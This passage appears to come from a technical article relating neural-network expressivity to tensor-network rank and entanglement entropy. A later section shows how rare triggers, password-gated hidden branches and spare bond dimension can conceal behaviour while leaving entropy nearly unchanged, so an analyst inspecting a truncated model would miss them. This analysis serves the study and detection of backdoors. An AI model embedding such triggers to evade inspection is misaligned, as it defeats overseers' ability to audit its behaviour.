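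A layered neural network contains many loops, because each hidden value usually feeds many units in the next layer and the outputs of those units recombine in later layers. So even a network built only from multiplications and sums is generally not a chain or a tree, and rewriting it as one can require a very large bond dimension.

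## Proofs of how much entanglement neural networks can generate

Real neural networks are not tensor trains, so the guarantees above apply to them only if their functions have small ranks. Researchers have mostly studied these ranks in simplified designs that keep a real network's wiring but replace its nonlinear steps with multiplication. The simplest of these designs are exactly tensor networks shaped like trees or chains. When the wiring is closer to a modern model's, the proofs allow very large ranks.

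### Exact trees and chains

A convolutional network applies the same small calculation at every location in an image and keeps a list of numbers, its channels, for each location. A *convolutional arithmetic circuit* is a version of such a network that uses only multiplications and sums, so it computes a polynomial determined by its weights. Each layer mixes the channels at every location with a weight matrix, then multiplies together the results from a window of neighbouring locations, channel by channel. After the mixing step, an ordinary convolutional network instead applies a function such as ReLU and takes the average or maximum over the window. *On the Expressive Power of Deep Learning* (2015) identified convolutional arithmetic circuits with hierarchical tensor decompositions, which are tree-shaped tensor networks.

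The match is exact only if the windows don't overlap. Without overlap, each list of channels feeds a single calculation in the next layer, so the connections form a tree, and the bond dimension of a link is the number of channels it carries. Removing certain sets of links separates A from B, and the bond dimensions in each set can be multiplied together. Levine and colleagues proved that the smallest such product is an upper bound on the rank across the cut, and that networks reach it under fairly general conditions.

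For example, suppose a network has 16 image patches in a row, 64 channels throughout and windows of size two. If A is the left half of the row, it connects to the right half only at the top of the tree, so removing one link separates them and the rank is at most 64. If A instead contains every other patch, each of the eight bottom windows has one patch from each side. Separating the sides then requires removing eight links, which allows a rank of up to $64^8$, or about $2.8\times10^{14}$.

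Recurrent networks have a similar tensor-based version. An ordinary recurrent network adds the new input to its hidden values and applies a nonlinear function, while a *recurrent arithmetic circuit* multiplies them:

$$h_t=(W_{\mathrm H}\,h_{t-1})\odot(W_{\mathrm I}\,x_t),$$

where $x_t$ is a list of $M$ numbers that encodes the $t$th input, $h_t$ holds $R$ hidden values, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Levine, Sharir and colleagues (2017), in *On the Long-Term Memory of Deep Recurrent Networks*, showed that this network is a tensor train of bond dimension $R$. For a sequence of $T$ inputs, the rank across the middle is exactly $\min(R,M^{T/2})$ for almost all weights, meaning that randomly drawn weights are an exception with probability zero. A network with 100 hidden values therefore never has a rank above 100, however long the sequence. For this design and for the convolutional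 tree, an analyst could compute the total squared residual exactly, as long as the explanation has a similar form.

### Reusing intermediate results

Most convolutional networks slide their windows one step at a time, so the windows overlap and each list of channels enters several calculations. Recurrent networks often stack several layers, and each layer sends its output both to the layer above and to its own next time step. Both designs use the same list of numbers more than once, which a computer can do by copying the list with very little computation. Levine, Sharir and colleagues (2018), in *Quantum Entanglement in Deep Learning Architectures*, prove that a tensor network cannot make such a copy, using an argument that resembles the no-cloning theorem of quantum physics.

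This is because tensor networks are linear in each table they contain. If a network takes in a vector $v$ once, doubling $v$ doubles the result. But two copies of $v$ form a table with entries $v_jv_k$, and doubling $v$ multiplies those entries by four, so no fixed set of tables can produce two copies of every $v$ from a single input of it.

Levine and colleagues get around this by recomputing the intermediate result for each use, on a separate branch with its own copy of the original inputs. The real network's function is the part of the resulting larger table in which all copies of an input agree. Each extra branch can add links across the cut, so the limit on the rank rises.

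A short calculation shows how reuse raises the rank itself. Suppose an intermediate value has rank 2:

$$s=u_1(a)v_1(b)+u_2(a)v_2(b).$$

If the next layer uses $s$ twice and multiplies the results, it gets

$$s^2=u_1^2v_1^2+2u_1u_2\,v_1v_2+u_2^2v_2^2,$$

which has three terms. In general, if $s$ has $R$ terms, then $s^p$ has up to $\binom{R+p-1}{p}$, the number of ways to choose $p$ items from $R$ types with repetition. With $R=10$ and $p=10$, that is 92,378.

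The same formula appears in the theorem of 2017 on recurrent networks with two layers. Levine and colleagues choose weights for which the matrix across the middle of the sequence is a matrix of rank $\min(M,R)$ with every entry raised to the power $T/2$. They show that its rank reaches the maximum, and that almost all other weights do at least as well:

$$\text{rank}\;\ge\;\binom{\min(M,R)+T/2-1}{T/2}.$$

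With $M=R=10$ and 20 inputs, one layer has a rank of 10 and two layers have a rank of at least 92,378. With 40 inputs, the rank is still 10 for one layer but at least 10,015,005 for two. The two-layer network carries only 20 hidden values from one step to the next. The rank is conjectured to grow even faster in networks with more than two layers, and this remains a conjecture in a later version of the work, *Depth Enables Long-Term Memory for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020).

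For a fixed number of hidden values, the rank in this formula grows as a power of the sequence length, so its logarithm grows only like $\log T$. Levine and colleagues (2018) present this as a lower bound on the maximum entanglement entropy, which would mean that a deep recurrent network can have an entropy of order $\log|A|$, more than an area law allows in one dimension. But their proof bounds the logarithm of the rank, which is an upper limit on the entropy, so it shows only that this limit rises with the sequence length.

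Overlapping windows have a larger effect. Consider a convolutional arithmetic circuit with $L$ layers and windows $w$ pixels wide, applied to an image, and let A be a square region with sides of $\alpha$ pixels. The same paper gives the bound

$$S_{\max}(A)\;\ge\;c\,\min\bigl(\alpha^2,\;L\,w\,\alpha\bigr)$$

for some constant $c$. For regions with sides shorter than $Lw$, the first term is the smaller, so the network can reach a volume law. With windows of 5 by 5 pixels and 20 layers, $Lw=100$, and the authors conclude that an ordinary-sized network can produce volume-law entropy in systems of up to 100 by 100.

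Their proof builds on *On the Expressive Power of Overlapping Architectures of Deep Learning* (2017), which showed that overlapping windows can exponentially increase what a network can represent. After 20 layers with windows 5 pixels wide, one output depends on a patch 81 pixels wide. The proof uses weights that pair pixels inside A with pixels outside it, within this reach, and make the network compute whether each pair matches. This is the equality function again, with each pair split across the boundary of A, and its entropy grows with the number of pairs. If the reach is larger than A, almost every pixel in A can have a partner outside.

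Many convolutional networks also shrink the image between layers. If each layer halves the height and width, the guaranteed entropy falls to $c\min(\alpha^2,w\alpha)$. This is a lower bound on the maximum entropy, so its fall doesn't show that the maximum itself falls, although the paper takes it as a sign that shrinking reduces the network's capacity. The bounds for overlapping windows and stacked layers show that networks of ordinary size can exceed the small ranks of trees and chains, but they can't rule anything out.

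### Self-attention

Most language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector of $d$ numbers for every token, where $d$ is the model's width, and updates the vectors layer by layer. *Self-attention*, the step that moves information between tokens, computes three vectors from each token's current vector: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The scores $q_i\cdot k_j$ determine how much token $j$ contributes to the update of token $i$. An ordinary transformer passes these scores through softmax, which makes them positive and scales them to sum to 1.

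Levine, Wies and colleagues (2020), in *The Depth-to-Width Interplay in Self-Attention*, removed softmax, the ReLU activations and the normalisation steps to obtain a network they could analyse. Each layer has several *heads*, which carry out the calculation in parallel with different weights. For one head, the stripped version is

$$y_i=\sum_j (q_i\cdot k_j)\,v_j .$$

Queries, keys and values are all linear in the layer's input, so the output is a polynomial of degree 3. The degree is $3^L$ after $L$ layers because each layer triples it.

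The rank depends on whether the depth is above or below $\log_3 d$. Let $H$ be the number of heads. For $L<\log_3 d$, almost all weights satisfy

$$3^{L-2}\bigl(\log_3(d-H)+2-L-\log_3 2\bigr)\;\le\;\log_3(\text{rank})\;\le\;\frac{3^L-1}{2}\log_3(d+H).$$

For $L>\log_3 d$, leaving out smaller corrections, they satisfy

$$\tfrac12\,d\,L\;\lesssim\;\log_3(\text{rank})\;\lesssim\;2\,d\,L .$$

Below the threshold, each extra layer roughly triples the exponent. Above it, depth and width contribute equally, because the limit is now the number of independent products the network can form from $d$ values.

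GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 96 layers, 96 heads and a width of 12,288. The threshold for that width is between eight and nine layers. A stripped network of this width with six layers has a rank between about $3^{319}$ and $3^{3{,}120}$. With all 96 layers and the corrections included, the bounds are about $3^{524{,}000}$ and a little over $3^{2{,}000{,}000}$.

These numbers are larger than the table of inputs allows. GPT-3 accepts up to 2,048 tokens from a vocabulary of about 50,000, so half of a full-length input has about $50{,}000^{1024}$ settings, or roughly $3^{10{,}090}$. Each setting is one row of the matrix, and a matrix's rank cannot exceed its number of rows, so the upper bound excludes no function of real prompts. The theorem's bound can exceed this limit because the theorem lets each input be any vector of real numbers.

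Levine and colleagues prove that a stripped self-attention network has the same rank across every cut that divides its inputs into equal halves. Reordering the inputs therefore doesn't lower the rank at the middle link of its tensor train either, although it did for the equality function.

### How well the simplified networks match real ones

Levine and colleagues defend their simplifications by citing experiments. In one, a transformer that carried out all its self-attention steps before its ReLU steps predicted text almost as well as one with the usual arrangement (a perplexity of 18.82 against 18.63, where lower is better). They argue that self-attention accounts for how the inputs combine, since only self-attention moves information between tokens. Another study found that transformers without softmax performed about as well as those with it on most of a set of artificial tasks.

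This defence works better for the lower bounds than for the upper ones. In the earlier example with three ReLU units, the first layer computed a single number, the difference between two strings, and the network had rank $2^n$. A polynomial of degree $p$ in that number has rank at most $p+1$. So putting ReLU back can raise the rank far above the limit for polynomials.

Softmax can also lower entanglement. *Entanglement and optimization within autoregressive neural quantum states* (2025) compared ways of normalising the outputs of random recurrent networks. Softmax lowered entanglement in part of the range tested and made it vary less between networks. The study applied softmax to the networks' outputs, not to attention scores, so the result only suggests that softmax might have similar effects in transformers.

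Levine and colleagues tested their prediction about depth on ordinary transformers, with softmax, ReLU and normalisation. They trained networks with 6, 12, 18, 24, 30, 36 and 48 layers, ranging from a million to 600 million parameters. For each depth, they found the width beyond which the next deeper network predicted text better at the same total size. The logarithm of this width rose almost linearly with depth ($R^2=0.998$), as predicted.

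However, the fitted slope was far from the theoretical one. With a threshold at $\log_3 d$, the width has to triple for every extra layer, but the fitted width grew by about 6% per layer. For 36 layers, the threshold is a width of about $1.5\times10^{17}$ according to the formula and about 1,100 according to the fit. The experiments support an exponential relationship but not the numbers in the theorem. In small networks, extra depth also made predictions worse, which the theory did not predict.

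In 2020 the fit drew attention as a guide to building larger models. It implied that GPT-3 was too deep and should have had 80 layers, and that a trillion-parameter model should have a width of about 30,000. These recommendations were extrapolated from much smaller networks and are now mainly of historical interest.

### A bottleneck at the vocabulary

A transformer first converts each token into a vector with an embedding matrix, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. The rank $r$ of this matrix can't exceed the width or the vocabulary size. Wies, Levine and colleagues (2021), in *Which Transformer architecture fits my data?*, proved that for the same stripped networks, up to logarithmic factors,

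$$\log(\text{rank of the function})\;\lesssim\;L\cdot\min(r,d).$$

The proof counts monomials, which are products of powers of the input variables. A monomial is a function of A times a function of B, so it has rank 1, and the rank of a polynomial is at most its number of monomials. If the embedding has rank $r$, each token's vector has only $r$ independent coordinates, however wide the network is. A careful count then gives a limit of order $(3^L+r)^r$, which doesn't depend on the number of tokens, while a simpler count would grow with it.

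For a model that reads text one byte at a time, $r$ is at most about 256, so the bound for a width of 4,096 is no higher than for a width of 256. Wies and colleagues found signs of this in ordinary transformers. They trained networks of 24 and 48 layers with vocabularies of 257, 500 and 2,000 tokens, and with smaller vocabularies the deeper networks began to do better at smaller widths. To check that this was due to rank rather than vocabulary size, they kept 2,000 tokens but restricted the embedding to rank 500. The deeper network then did better once the shallower one reached a width of 504.

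They also estimated that, without such bottlenecks, the language model ALBERT could have performed as well with about 75% of its parameters, and the largest T5 model with about 55%. Most language models have vocabularies much larger than their width, so the embedding doesn't lower their limit.

The lower bound also needs long inputs. For token inputs, Wies and colleagues prove it only as the number of tokens goes to infinity, and they conjecture that a length of order $rL/\log_3 r$ is enough. For GPT-3's dimensions, that length is about 138,000 tokens, while the model's limit is 2,048.

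### Entangling power

Wang, Paul and Fu (2026), in *Entangling power of neural networks*, separate what crosses a cut from what a network does with it afterwards. They write the function as

$$f(a,b)=g\bigl(\phi_A(a),\phi_B(b)\bigr).$$

The *encoders* $\phi_A$ and $\phi_B$ each turn one side's inputs into $K$ numbers, and the *decoder* $g$ combines the two lists into the output. $K$ is the *latent width*. The encoders can be any functions, even ones that no computer could evaluate, so the theorem restricts only the decoder.

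If the decoder is a polynomial of degree at most $p$ in each of its two lists, the rank of $f$ across the cut is at most

$$\binom{K+p}{p}.$$

The proof is short. There are exactly $\binom{K+p}{p}$ monomials of degree at most $p$ in $K$ variables. For $K=2$ and $p=2$, for example, they are $1$, $u_1$, $u_2$, $u_1^2$, $u_1u_2$ and $u_2^2$. Call the monomials $m_1,m_2,\dots$ and group the terms of the decoder by the monomial in $A$'s numbers that they contain:

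$$g(u,v)=\sum_i m_i(u)\,h_i(v).$$

Substituting $\phi_A(a)$ for $u$ and $\phi_B(b)$ for $v$ turns each monomial into a function of $a$ times a function of $b$, so the rank is at most the number of monomials. For the earlier example $-(t-u)^2$, which has one number on each side and degree 2, the formula gives $\binom{3}{2}=3$, which is the exact rank.

With $K=64$ and $p=8$, the limit is

$$\binom{72}{8}=11{,}969{,}016{,}345\approx1.2\times10^{10}.$$

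A decoder of degree 8 can produce a rank of about 12 billion from 64 numbers, while a decoder of degree 1 reaches only 65. A tensor train joins the two sides at a link by multiplying each number from one side by a number from the other, so it would need a bond dimension of about 12 billion to match the degree 8 decoder.

The formula is also exact, because if each side has at least $\binom{K+p}{p}$ settings, some choice of encoders and decoder produces a function with that rank and equal singular values. The entropy is then $\log_2\binom{K+p}{p}$ bits, about 33.5 in the example. Wang and colleagues define the *entangling power* as the number of equal terms that would give the maximum entropy. Here the entangling power is also $\binom{K+p}{p}$.

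If neither side has more than $\binom{K+p}{p}$ settings, these networks can represent every function of the two sides. A 33-bit string has about 8.6 billion settings, so 64 numbers and degree 8 are enough for any function of two 33-bit strings. The encoder assigns each string a point in the latent space, chosen so that some polynomial of degree 8 equals 1 there and 0 at all the other points. Such points exist because a polynomial of degree 8 in 64 variables has about 12 billion coefficients, more than the number of points. For each pair of strings, the decoder multiplies the two strings' polynomials by the function's value for that pair, then adds up the results.

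The decoder itself, however, may have more than $10^{20}$ coefficients. A real network with 64 latent values could represent only a tiny fraction of these functions. The theorem limits the decoder's degree, but not the number of steps or parameters needed to compute it.

For the equality function, a single latent number is enough. Read each $n$-bit string as a whole number between 0 and $D-1$, where $D=2^n$, and let $\omega=e^{2\pi i/D}$, a complex number whose powers are $D$ equally spaced points on a circle. The encoders produce $u=\omega^{a}$ and $v=\omega^{-b}$, and the decoder is

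$$g(u,v)=\frac1D\sum_{\ell=0}^{D-1}(uv)^\ell .$$

If $a=b$, then $uv=1$ and the average is 1. Otherwise the terms cancel and the average is 0. For example, two-bit strings have $\omega=i$, so if $a-b=1$, the four terms are $1$, $i$, $-1$ and $-i$, which add up to 0. The decoder has degree 3, so the rank can be at most $\binom{4}{3}=4$, which the equality function reaches.

For 20-bit strings, one latent number requires a decoder of degree 1,048,575. A decoder of degree 1 requires 1,048,575 latent numbers, while one of degree 20 requires only eight. Wang and colleagues also describe a simple network with one number per bit on each side. It encodes each bit as $1$ or $-1$ and multiplies the factors $(1+u_jv_j)/2$, each of which is 1 if a pair of bits matches and 0 if it doesn't. About $n$ units that square their inputs, arranged in about $\log n$ layers, can compute this product.

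If there is no limit on what the decoder can compute, one number per side is always enough, because each number can identify its side's entire input and the decoder can look up the answer. So an analyst who finds that only a few numbers pass between two parts of a network still needs to know what the later layers can compute from them.

### Limits from the number of nonlinear units

Paul (2025), in *Bound on entanglement in neural quantum states*, derives an upper limit that keeps some of the nonlinear steps. In a network that passes information only forwards, with $k$ nonlinear units, the output depends on the inputs only through at most $k+1$ weighted sums. If the units are smooth and the weighted sums stay within a fixed range, a polynomial can approximate the function with an error that shrinks exponentially as its degree grows. Counting terms, as in the last theorem, then gives

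$$S(A)\;\le\;c\,k\log n$$

for $n$ inputs. A volume law therefore requires the number of units to grow at least as fast as $n/\log n$.

The fixed range is essential. The network for equality with three ReLU units has an entropy of $n$ bits, far above $\log n$, because its weights double from one bit to the next. The proof doesn't cover ReLU, which isn't smooth, but Paul's simulations with ReLU showed similar growth when the weights had ordinary sizes.

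The formula gives no useful limit for language models. A standard transformer has $4d$ ReLU-type units per token in each layer. With GPT-3's dimensions, that is about 4.7 million units per token across all layers, while each token can add at most about 16 bits to the entropy.

For small networks, however, these bounds can exclude some entropies. Suppose a network has 12 layers of 64 units, every unit squares a weighted sum, and later layers receive the inputs only through the first layer. Its output is a polynomial of degree $2^{12}=4{,}096$ in 64 weighted sums. Paul's formula for such networks limits the entropy to about 1,472 bits, and the count of Wang and colleagues limits it to $\log_2\binom{4160}{64}$, or about 473 bits. If an input of 2,000 bits is divided in half, the largest possible entropy is 1,000 bits, so the tighter bound excludes more than half of the range but still allows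 a rank of about $10^{142}$.

### Finite precision

Computers store numbers with a limited number of bits, which gives a limit for any decoder, with softmax, ReLU and everything else in place. Suppose A can influence the output only through $K$ numbers of $b$ bits each. Together, these can take at most $2^{Kb}$ different values. If two settings of A produce the same values, the output is the same for every setting of B, so the two rows of the matrix are identical. The matrix therefore has at most $2^{Kb}$ different rows, and

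$$\text{rank}\;\le\;2^{Kb}.$$

Lu, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) apply this argument to networks that predict a sequence one item at a time in *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws of Neural Quantum States*. They also prove a version for networks that store real numbers. If small changes in those numbers change the predictions only slightly, rounding them gives a similar limit for a close approximation of the function.

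With 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, the limit on the rank is $2^{65{,}536}$. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, A has fewer possible settings than this unless it contains about 4,200 tokens or more, so the limit excludes nothing for shorter inputs. For longer inputs, it excludes only functions that need more than 65,536 bits of information about A. A concealed capability could need far less. Storing an entire hidden request of 1,000 tokens would take about 16,000 bits, and reporting whether a trigger has appeared takes one bit. To lower the limit to a rank of 256, an analyst would have to show that the residual depends on only 8 bits of information about A.

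Transformers can carry even more information across a cut because they keep the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory. This key–value cache grows with the length of the text, and the limit on that information grows with it. With GPT-3's dimensions, the cache holds about 2.4 million numbers per token. At 16 bits each, that is 38 million bits to describe a token's context, while the token itself carries fewer than 16 bits.

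Lu and colleagues observed the effect of the cache when they trained recurrent networks and transformers to reproduce a quantum state on grids from 7 by 7 to 10 by 10. In this state, the information shared between two halves of the grid grows with the grid's side length. The recurrent networks needed more hidden values as the grid grew, while the transformers needed almost the same width. Input order also affected the width a recurrent network needed. For a state of two strings whose paired bits almost always match, that width grew with the number of pairs if one string came after the other, and stayed nearly constant if the two were interleaved.

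### Capacity and trained models

The lower bounds in these proofs show how much entanglement an architecture can generate, but a particular trained model may generate much less. To reach the maximum entropy, the proofs choose weights by hand, such as those that pair up pixels across a boundary, and training may never produce similar weights.

The results for "almost all weights" concern the rank, which ignores the size of the terms, so they are less informative about trained models than they seem. If every weight of the stripped transformer is zero, its function is zero and has rank 0. If each weight is then changed by a random amount of about a billionth, the rank satisfies the theorem's lower bound with probability 1. That bound can be astronomically large, yet the output on ordinary inputs is still almost exactly zero. A trained network may well have the full rank that its design allows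 and still be very close to a function of small rank.

Random weights can also give much less entropy than the best ones. Paul simulated networks with 22 inputs, a single nonlinear unit and an exponential output. With tanh, a smooth function with values between $-1$ and 1, the entropy grew roughly as the logarithm of the region's size. With ReLU, it stayed close to zero because a few inputs produced outputs so large that they dominated the rest.

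An upper bound proved for an architecture holds for every model with that architecture, however it was trained. It is so large because it must cover the most entangled function that any choice of weights can produce. A bound small enough to limit one model's hidden computation would have to use that model's weights.

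## Proofs that entanglement and computing power can come apart

Even if an analyst proved from a model's weights that its entanglement entropy is close to zero at every cut, the model could still behave differently on a rare input, or run a second program on it.

### A trigger that barely changes the entropy

Suppose a function of 20 bits returns 2 on one string, the trigger, and 1 on every other input. Cutting the input into its first ten and last ten bits gives a matrix with $N=1{,}024$ rows and $N$ columns. Without the trigger, every entry is 1, the rank is 1 and the entropy is 0. The trigger adds 1 to a single entry. This addition is the product of a test on the first ten bits and a test on the last ten, so the rank becomes 2.

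Two facts give the singular values. Their squares add up to the sum of all squared entries, which is $N^2-1+4$. And for a matrix of rank 2, the product of the two squares equals the sum of the squared determinants of all 2 by 2 blocks (any two rows with any two columns). A block of four 1s has determinant 0. A block containing the 2 has determinant 1 or $-1$, and there are $(N-1)^2$ of those. So

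$$\lambda_1^2+\lambda_2^2=N^2+3=1{,}048{,}579,\qquad \lambda_1^2\lambda_2^2=(N-1)^2=1{,}046{,}529 .$$

The smaller solution is $\lambda_2^2\approx0.998$, which makes $p_2\approx9.5\times10^{-7}$, about one millionth of the squared weight. The entropy is

$$S=p_2\log_2\frac1{p_2}+(1-p_2)\log_2\frac1{1-p_2}\approx2\times10^{-5}\text{ bits}.$$

On 40-bit inputs, the same trigger adds only about $4\times10^{-11}$ bits of entropy. It would be noticeable in the entropy only if the output on the trigger string were enormous. On 20-bit inputs, for example, an output of 1,001 on that string puts about half of the squared weight there and raises the entropy to almost 1 bit. Probabilities and yes-or-no answers can't have this effect because their range is fixed.

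A cap on the bond dimension is more informative, because the bond dimension counts every term regardless of size. But any spare capacity under the cap can still hold triggers. A trigger that responds to one string is a product of tests on single inputs, so it adds at most 1 to the bond dimension at each link, whatever the order of the inputs. If a model's ordinary function needs a bond dimension of 20 and the proved cap is 32, the model could contain 12 such triggers. Each can have an elaborate response, because in a language model the output token acts as one more input to the table, and a single product term can assign a different score to every token. One term can also cover many strings, such as all prompts with a certain word in third place and another in seventh.

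Truncating the model to its largest term at the middle cut gives a function that returns about 1.002 on the trigger string and almost exactly 1 elsewhere. An analyst who studies this truncated version will find no trigger, though the original still has one. Deploying the truncated version instead would remove the trigger, along with any legitimate behaviour that the model shows only on rare inputs.

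### Which entropies limit the bond dimension

Entanglement entropy belongs to a family, the *Rényi entropies*, which differ in how much weight they give to small terms:

$$S_\alpha=\frac1{1-\alpha}\log_2\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}.$$

This becomes the ordinary entanglement entropy as $\alpha$ approaches 1, and $S_0$ is the logarithm of the rank. Small terms contribute more as $\alpha$ decreases. For the trigger on 20 bits, $S_0$ is 1 bit, $S_{1/2}$ is 0.0028, $S_1$ is 0.00002 and $S_2$ is 0.000003.

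Schuch and colleagues worked out when these entropies determine whether a small tensor train can approximate a function. "Small" means that, for any fixed error, the bond dimension grows no faster than a power of the number of inputs. This depends on $\alpha$ and on how the entropy of a block of $L$ neighbouring inputs grows with $L$. In the table, $\kappa$ is a number between 0 and 1, and "undecided" means that some functions with this growth have a small approximation and others don't.

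| | Bounded, or grows like $\log L$ | Grows like $L^\kappa$ | Grows like $L$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha<1$ | small train exists | undecided | undecided |
| $\alpha=1$ (entanglement entropy) | undecided | undecided | no small train |
| $\alpha>1$ | undecided | no small train | no small train |

Only the entropies with $\alpha<1$ can guarantee a small train. For $\alpha=\tfrac12$ the reason is short. Let $Q=\sum_k\sqrt{p_k}$, so that $Q^2=2^{S_{1/2}}$. With the terms in decreasing order, the first $\chi$ square roots are all at least $\sqrt{p_\chi}$, so $\sqrt{p_\chi}\le Q/\chi$. Every discarded term is no larger than $p_\chi$, which gives

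$$\sum_{k>\chi}p_k\;\le\;\frac Q\chi\sum_{k>\chi}\sqrt{p_k}\;\le\;\frac{Q^2}\chi=\frac{2^{S_{1/2}}}\chi .$$

If $S_{1/2}$ across a cut is 10 bits, truncating to a bond dimension of a million discards at most about 0.1% of the squared weight at that cut. Verstraete and Cirac proved a bound of this kind for Rényi entropies with $\alpha<1$, and *Tree tensor network states represent low-energy states faithfully* (2025) extends such bounds from chains to trees.

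Ordinary entanglement entropy gives no such guarantee, even if it stays below a fixed limit, as Schuch and colleagues show. An example of their construction is a function of 40 inputs, each of which can be 0, 1 or 2. The string of all 2s has 95% of the function's squared weight. The other 5% is spread evenly over the strings whose two halves are identical and contain only 0s and 1s, which is the equality function with a small weight. At the middle cut, one term has a weight of 0.95 and $2^{20}$ terms share the remaining 0.05, so the entropy is about 1.3 bits.

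The product of 400 copies of this function, each with its own inputs, has 16,000 inputs. A block of neighbouring inputs has two ends, so it splits at most two copies, and its entropy is at most 2.6 bits. In the general construction, with $2N$ inputs per copy, $N^2$ copies and a weight of $1/N$ on the paired strings, the entropy never exceeds 4 bits.

Keeping only the largest term retains 95% of the weight of each copy, but only $0.95^{400}$, about one billionth, of the weight of the product. To retain 90% of the product's weight, a train must keep 99.5% of the million terms in every copy. A different design for the train can't avoid this, because the best approximation to a product of separate functions is itself a product. However, the result requires the inputs to stay in the given order, because interleaving the two halves of each copy would reduce the bond dimension to 3.

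A single copy illustrates the opposite case. As $N$ grows, the paired strings' share of the weight goes to zero, so a tensor train of bond dimension 1 approximates the function increasingly well, even though every Rényi entropy with $\alpha<1$ grows in proportion to the size of the block. But this approximation drops everything the function does on inputs without a 2, which could be the part that matters in a search for concealed behaviour.

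### A whole computation in a small branch

Physicists encountered a similar problem when they asked what gives quantum computers their advantage. By a known theorem, an ordinary computer can efficiently simulate a quantum computation on $n$ qubits (two-state quantum systems) if the logarithm of the rank is at most a constant times $\log n$ at every step and every cut. Van den Nest (2012), in *Universal quantum computation with little entanglement*, proves that nothing similar holds for entropy, unless ordinary computers are as powerful as quantum ones. Quantum computers can efficiently solve all the problems they normally can even if the entropy at every cut must stay below a limit that shrinks as the number of qubits grows.

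The proof adds one qubit as a switch. The computer starts with a squared weight of $1-\epsilon$ on the switch being 0 and $\epsilon$ on its being 1. It then applies each gate of the original computation only where the switch is 1. At every step the state is

$$\sqrt{1-\epsilon}\;(\text{all zeros, switch }0)\;+\;\sqrt{\epsilon}\;(\text{original computation, switch }1).$$

The first branch is a product state, while the second can have any amount of entanglement but carries only a fraction $\epsilon$ of the squared weight. If $\epsilon=0.0001$ and the original computation uses 100 qubits, the entanglement entropy between two halves is at most about 0.0065 bits.

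The modified computation must be run many times, because it outputs 1 with probability only $\epsilon p$, where $p$ is the probability that the original would output 1. If $\epsilon=10^{-4}$, a million runs would distinguish $p=\tfrac23$ from $p=\tfrac13$, with about 67 ones expected in the first case and 33 in the second.

The argument works for any measure that changes only slightly when the state changes slightly, which includes the Rényi entropies with $\alpha\ge1$. It doesn't work for rank or for Rényi entropies with $\alpha<1$. Van den Nest constructs states that are exponentially close to a product state even though their $S_\alpha$ with $\alpha<1$ grows in proportion to the number of qubits. He suggests that a small $S_\alpha$ in this range might again make a computation easy to simulate.

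The switch also works in classical networks. Suppose a function of 40 bits returns 1 unless its first 20 bits match a password, in which case it returns $H(x)$, where $x$ is the other 20 bits and $H$ is any function with values 1 and $-1$. Every output has magnitude 1, so the inputs that match the password carry only about one millionth of the function's squared weight. At a cut through the middle of $x$, the rank can be as high as 1,024, but the entropy is at most 0.00003 bits.

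A quantum computer reaches the hidden branch only by chance, so it has to repeat the computation, but anyone who knows the password can run a network's hidden function every time. Low entropy is therefore even less reassuring for a network than for a quantum computer. The theorem about rank is also of little use here, because it shows that an ordinary computer could do the calculation, which is already true of any neural network.

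### High entanglement without computing power

The equality function has the highest possible entropy at one cut but is trivial to compute. Similarly, Clifford circuits, a restricted family of quantum computations, can produce large entropies, yet ordinary computers can simulate them efficiently.

Too much entanglement can make a quantum state useless for computation. In *Most quantum states are too entangled to be useful as computational resources*, Gross, Flammia and Eisert (2008) consider a form of quantum computing that starts with one large entangled state. The computer measures the qubits one at a time, using earlier results to choose the next measurement. Their measure of entanglement is high when the state has only a tiny overlap with every product state. Each sequence of results then has a tiny probability, so a successful procedure must have a vast number of sequences that lead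 to a right answer. Coin flips will soon produce one of these sequences.

For 100 qubits, all but a fraction $e^{-10{,}000}$ of states are this entangled. Suppose that a procedure using such a state solves a problem at least half the time, and that answers are easy to check. Then an ordinary computer that replaces the measurement results with coin flips has a 99% chance of finding an answer within about 740,000 attempts.

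### Parity patterns instead of cuts

Other measures of a function's complexity can disagree completely with entanglement. Wang (2026), in *Expressibility of neural quantum states*, studies networks that physicists train to represent quantum states, and expands their functions in parity patterns. For a set $A$ of input bits, let $\chi_A(x)$ be 1 if an even number of those bits are 1, and $-1$ otherwise. Every function of $n$ bits is a weighted sum of the $2^n$ patterns, and its *Walsh complexity* is the sum of the absolute weights:

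$$f(x)=\sum_A\hat f(A)\,\chi_A(x),\qquad \|f\|_W=\sum_A|\hat f(A)| .$$

Wang's main example puts the bits in pairs:

$$f(x)=(-1)^{x_1x_2+x_3x_4+\dots+x_{n-1}x_n}.$$

Each pair contributes a factor of $-1$ if both of its bits are 1, and a factor of 1 otherwise. A tensor train only has to keep the first bit of a pair until it reads the second, so a bond dimension of 2 is enough, and the rank between pairs is 1. In terms of patterns, however, the factor for the first pair is

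$$\tfrac12\bigl(\chi_{\{1\}}+\chi_{\{2\}}+1-\chi_{\{1,2\}}\bigr).$$

Multiplying $n/2$ such factors produces all $2^n$ patterns, each with a weight of size $2^{-n/2}$. The Walsh complexity is therefore $2^{n/2}$, the largest possible value for a function whose outputs are 1 and $-1$. For 40 bits it exceeds a million. The parity of all 40 bits is a single pattern, so its Walsh complexity is 1.

Reordering the inputs changes the comparison. If the first bits of all the pairs come before all the second bits, the rank at the middle cut is also $2^{n/2}$. Walsh complexity stays the same under any reordering, but it depends on the choice of parity patterns as building blocks.

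Walsh complexity limits what some shallow networks can compute. An input bit, written as 1 or $-1$, has Walsh complexity 1. A weighted sum multiplies the largest complexity among its inputs by at most the sum of the weights' absolute values, and squaring a value at most squares its complexity. Suppose that every hidden unit squares its input, that the absolute values of the weights entering each unit, including the output, sum to at most 10, and that there are no added constants. The complexity is at most $10^2$ after one hidden layer and at most $(10\cdot10^2)^2=10^6$ after two. The output is a weighted sum of the second layer's values, so its complexity is at most $10^7$.

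For a target $f$ and a network $g$, the average of $f(x)g(x)$ over all inputs is at most the largest $|\hat f(A)|$ times $\|g\|_W$. The average would be 1 if the network reproduced $f$, but with 100 paired bits the bound is $2^{-50}\cdot10^7$, or about nine billionths. With three hidden layers the bound rises to 0.89, and with four it no longer rules out that the network reproduces $f$. In general, a network whose activations are polynomials of degree $p$ needs on the order of $\log_p n$ layers to approximate the paired-bit function.

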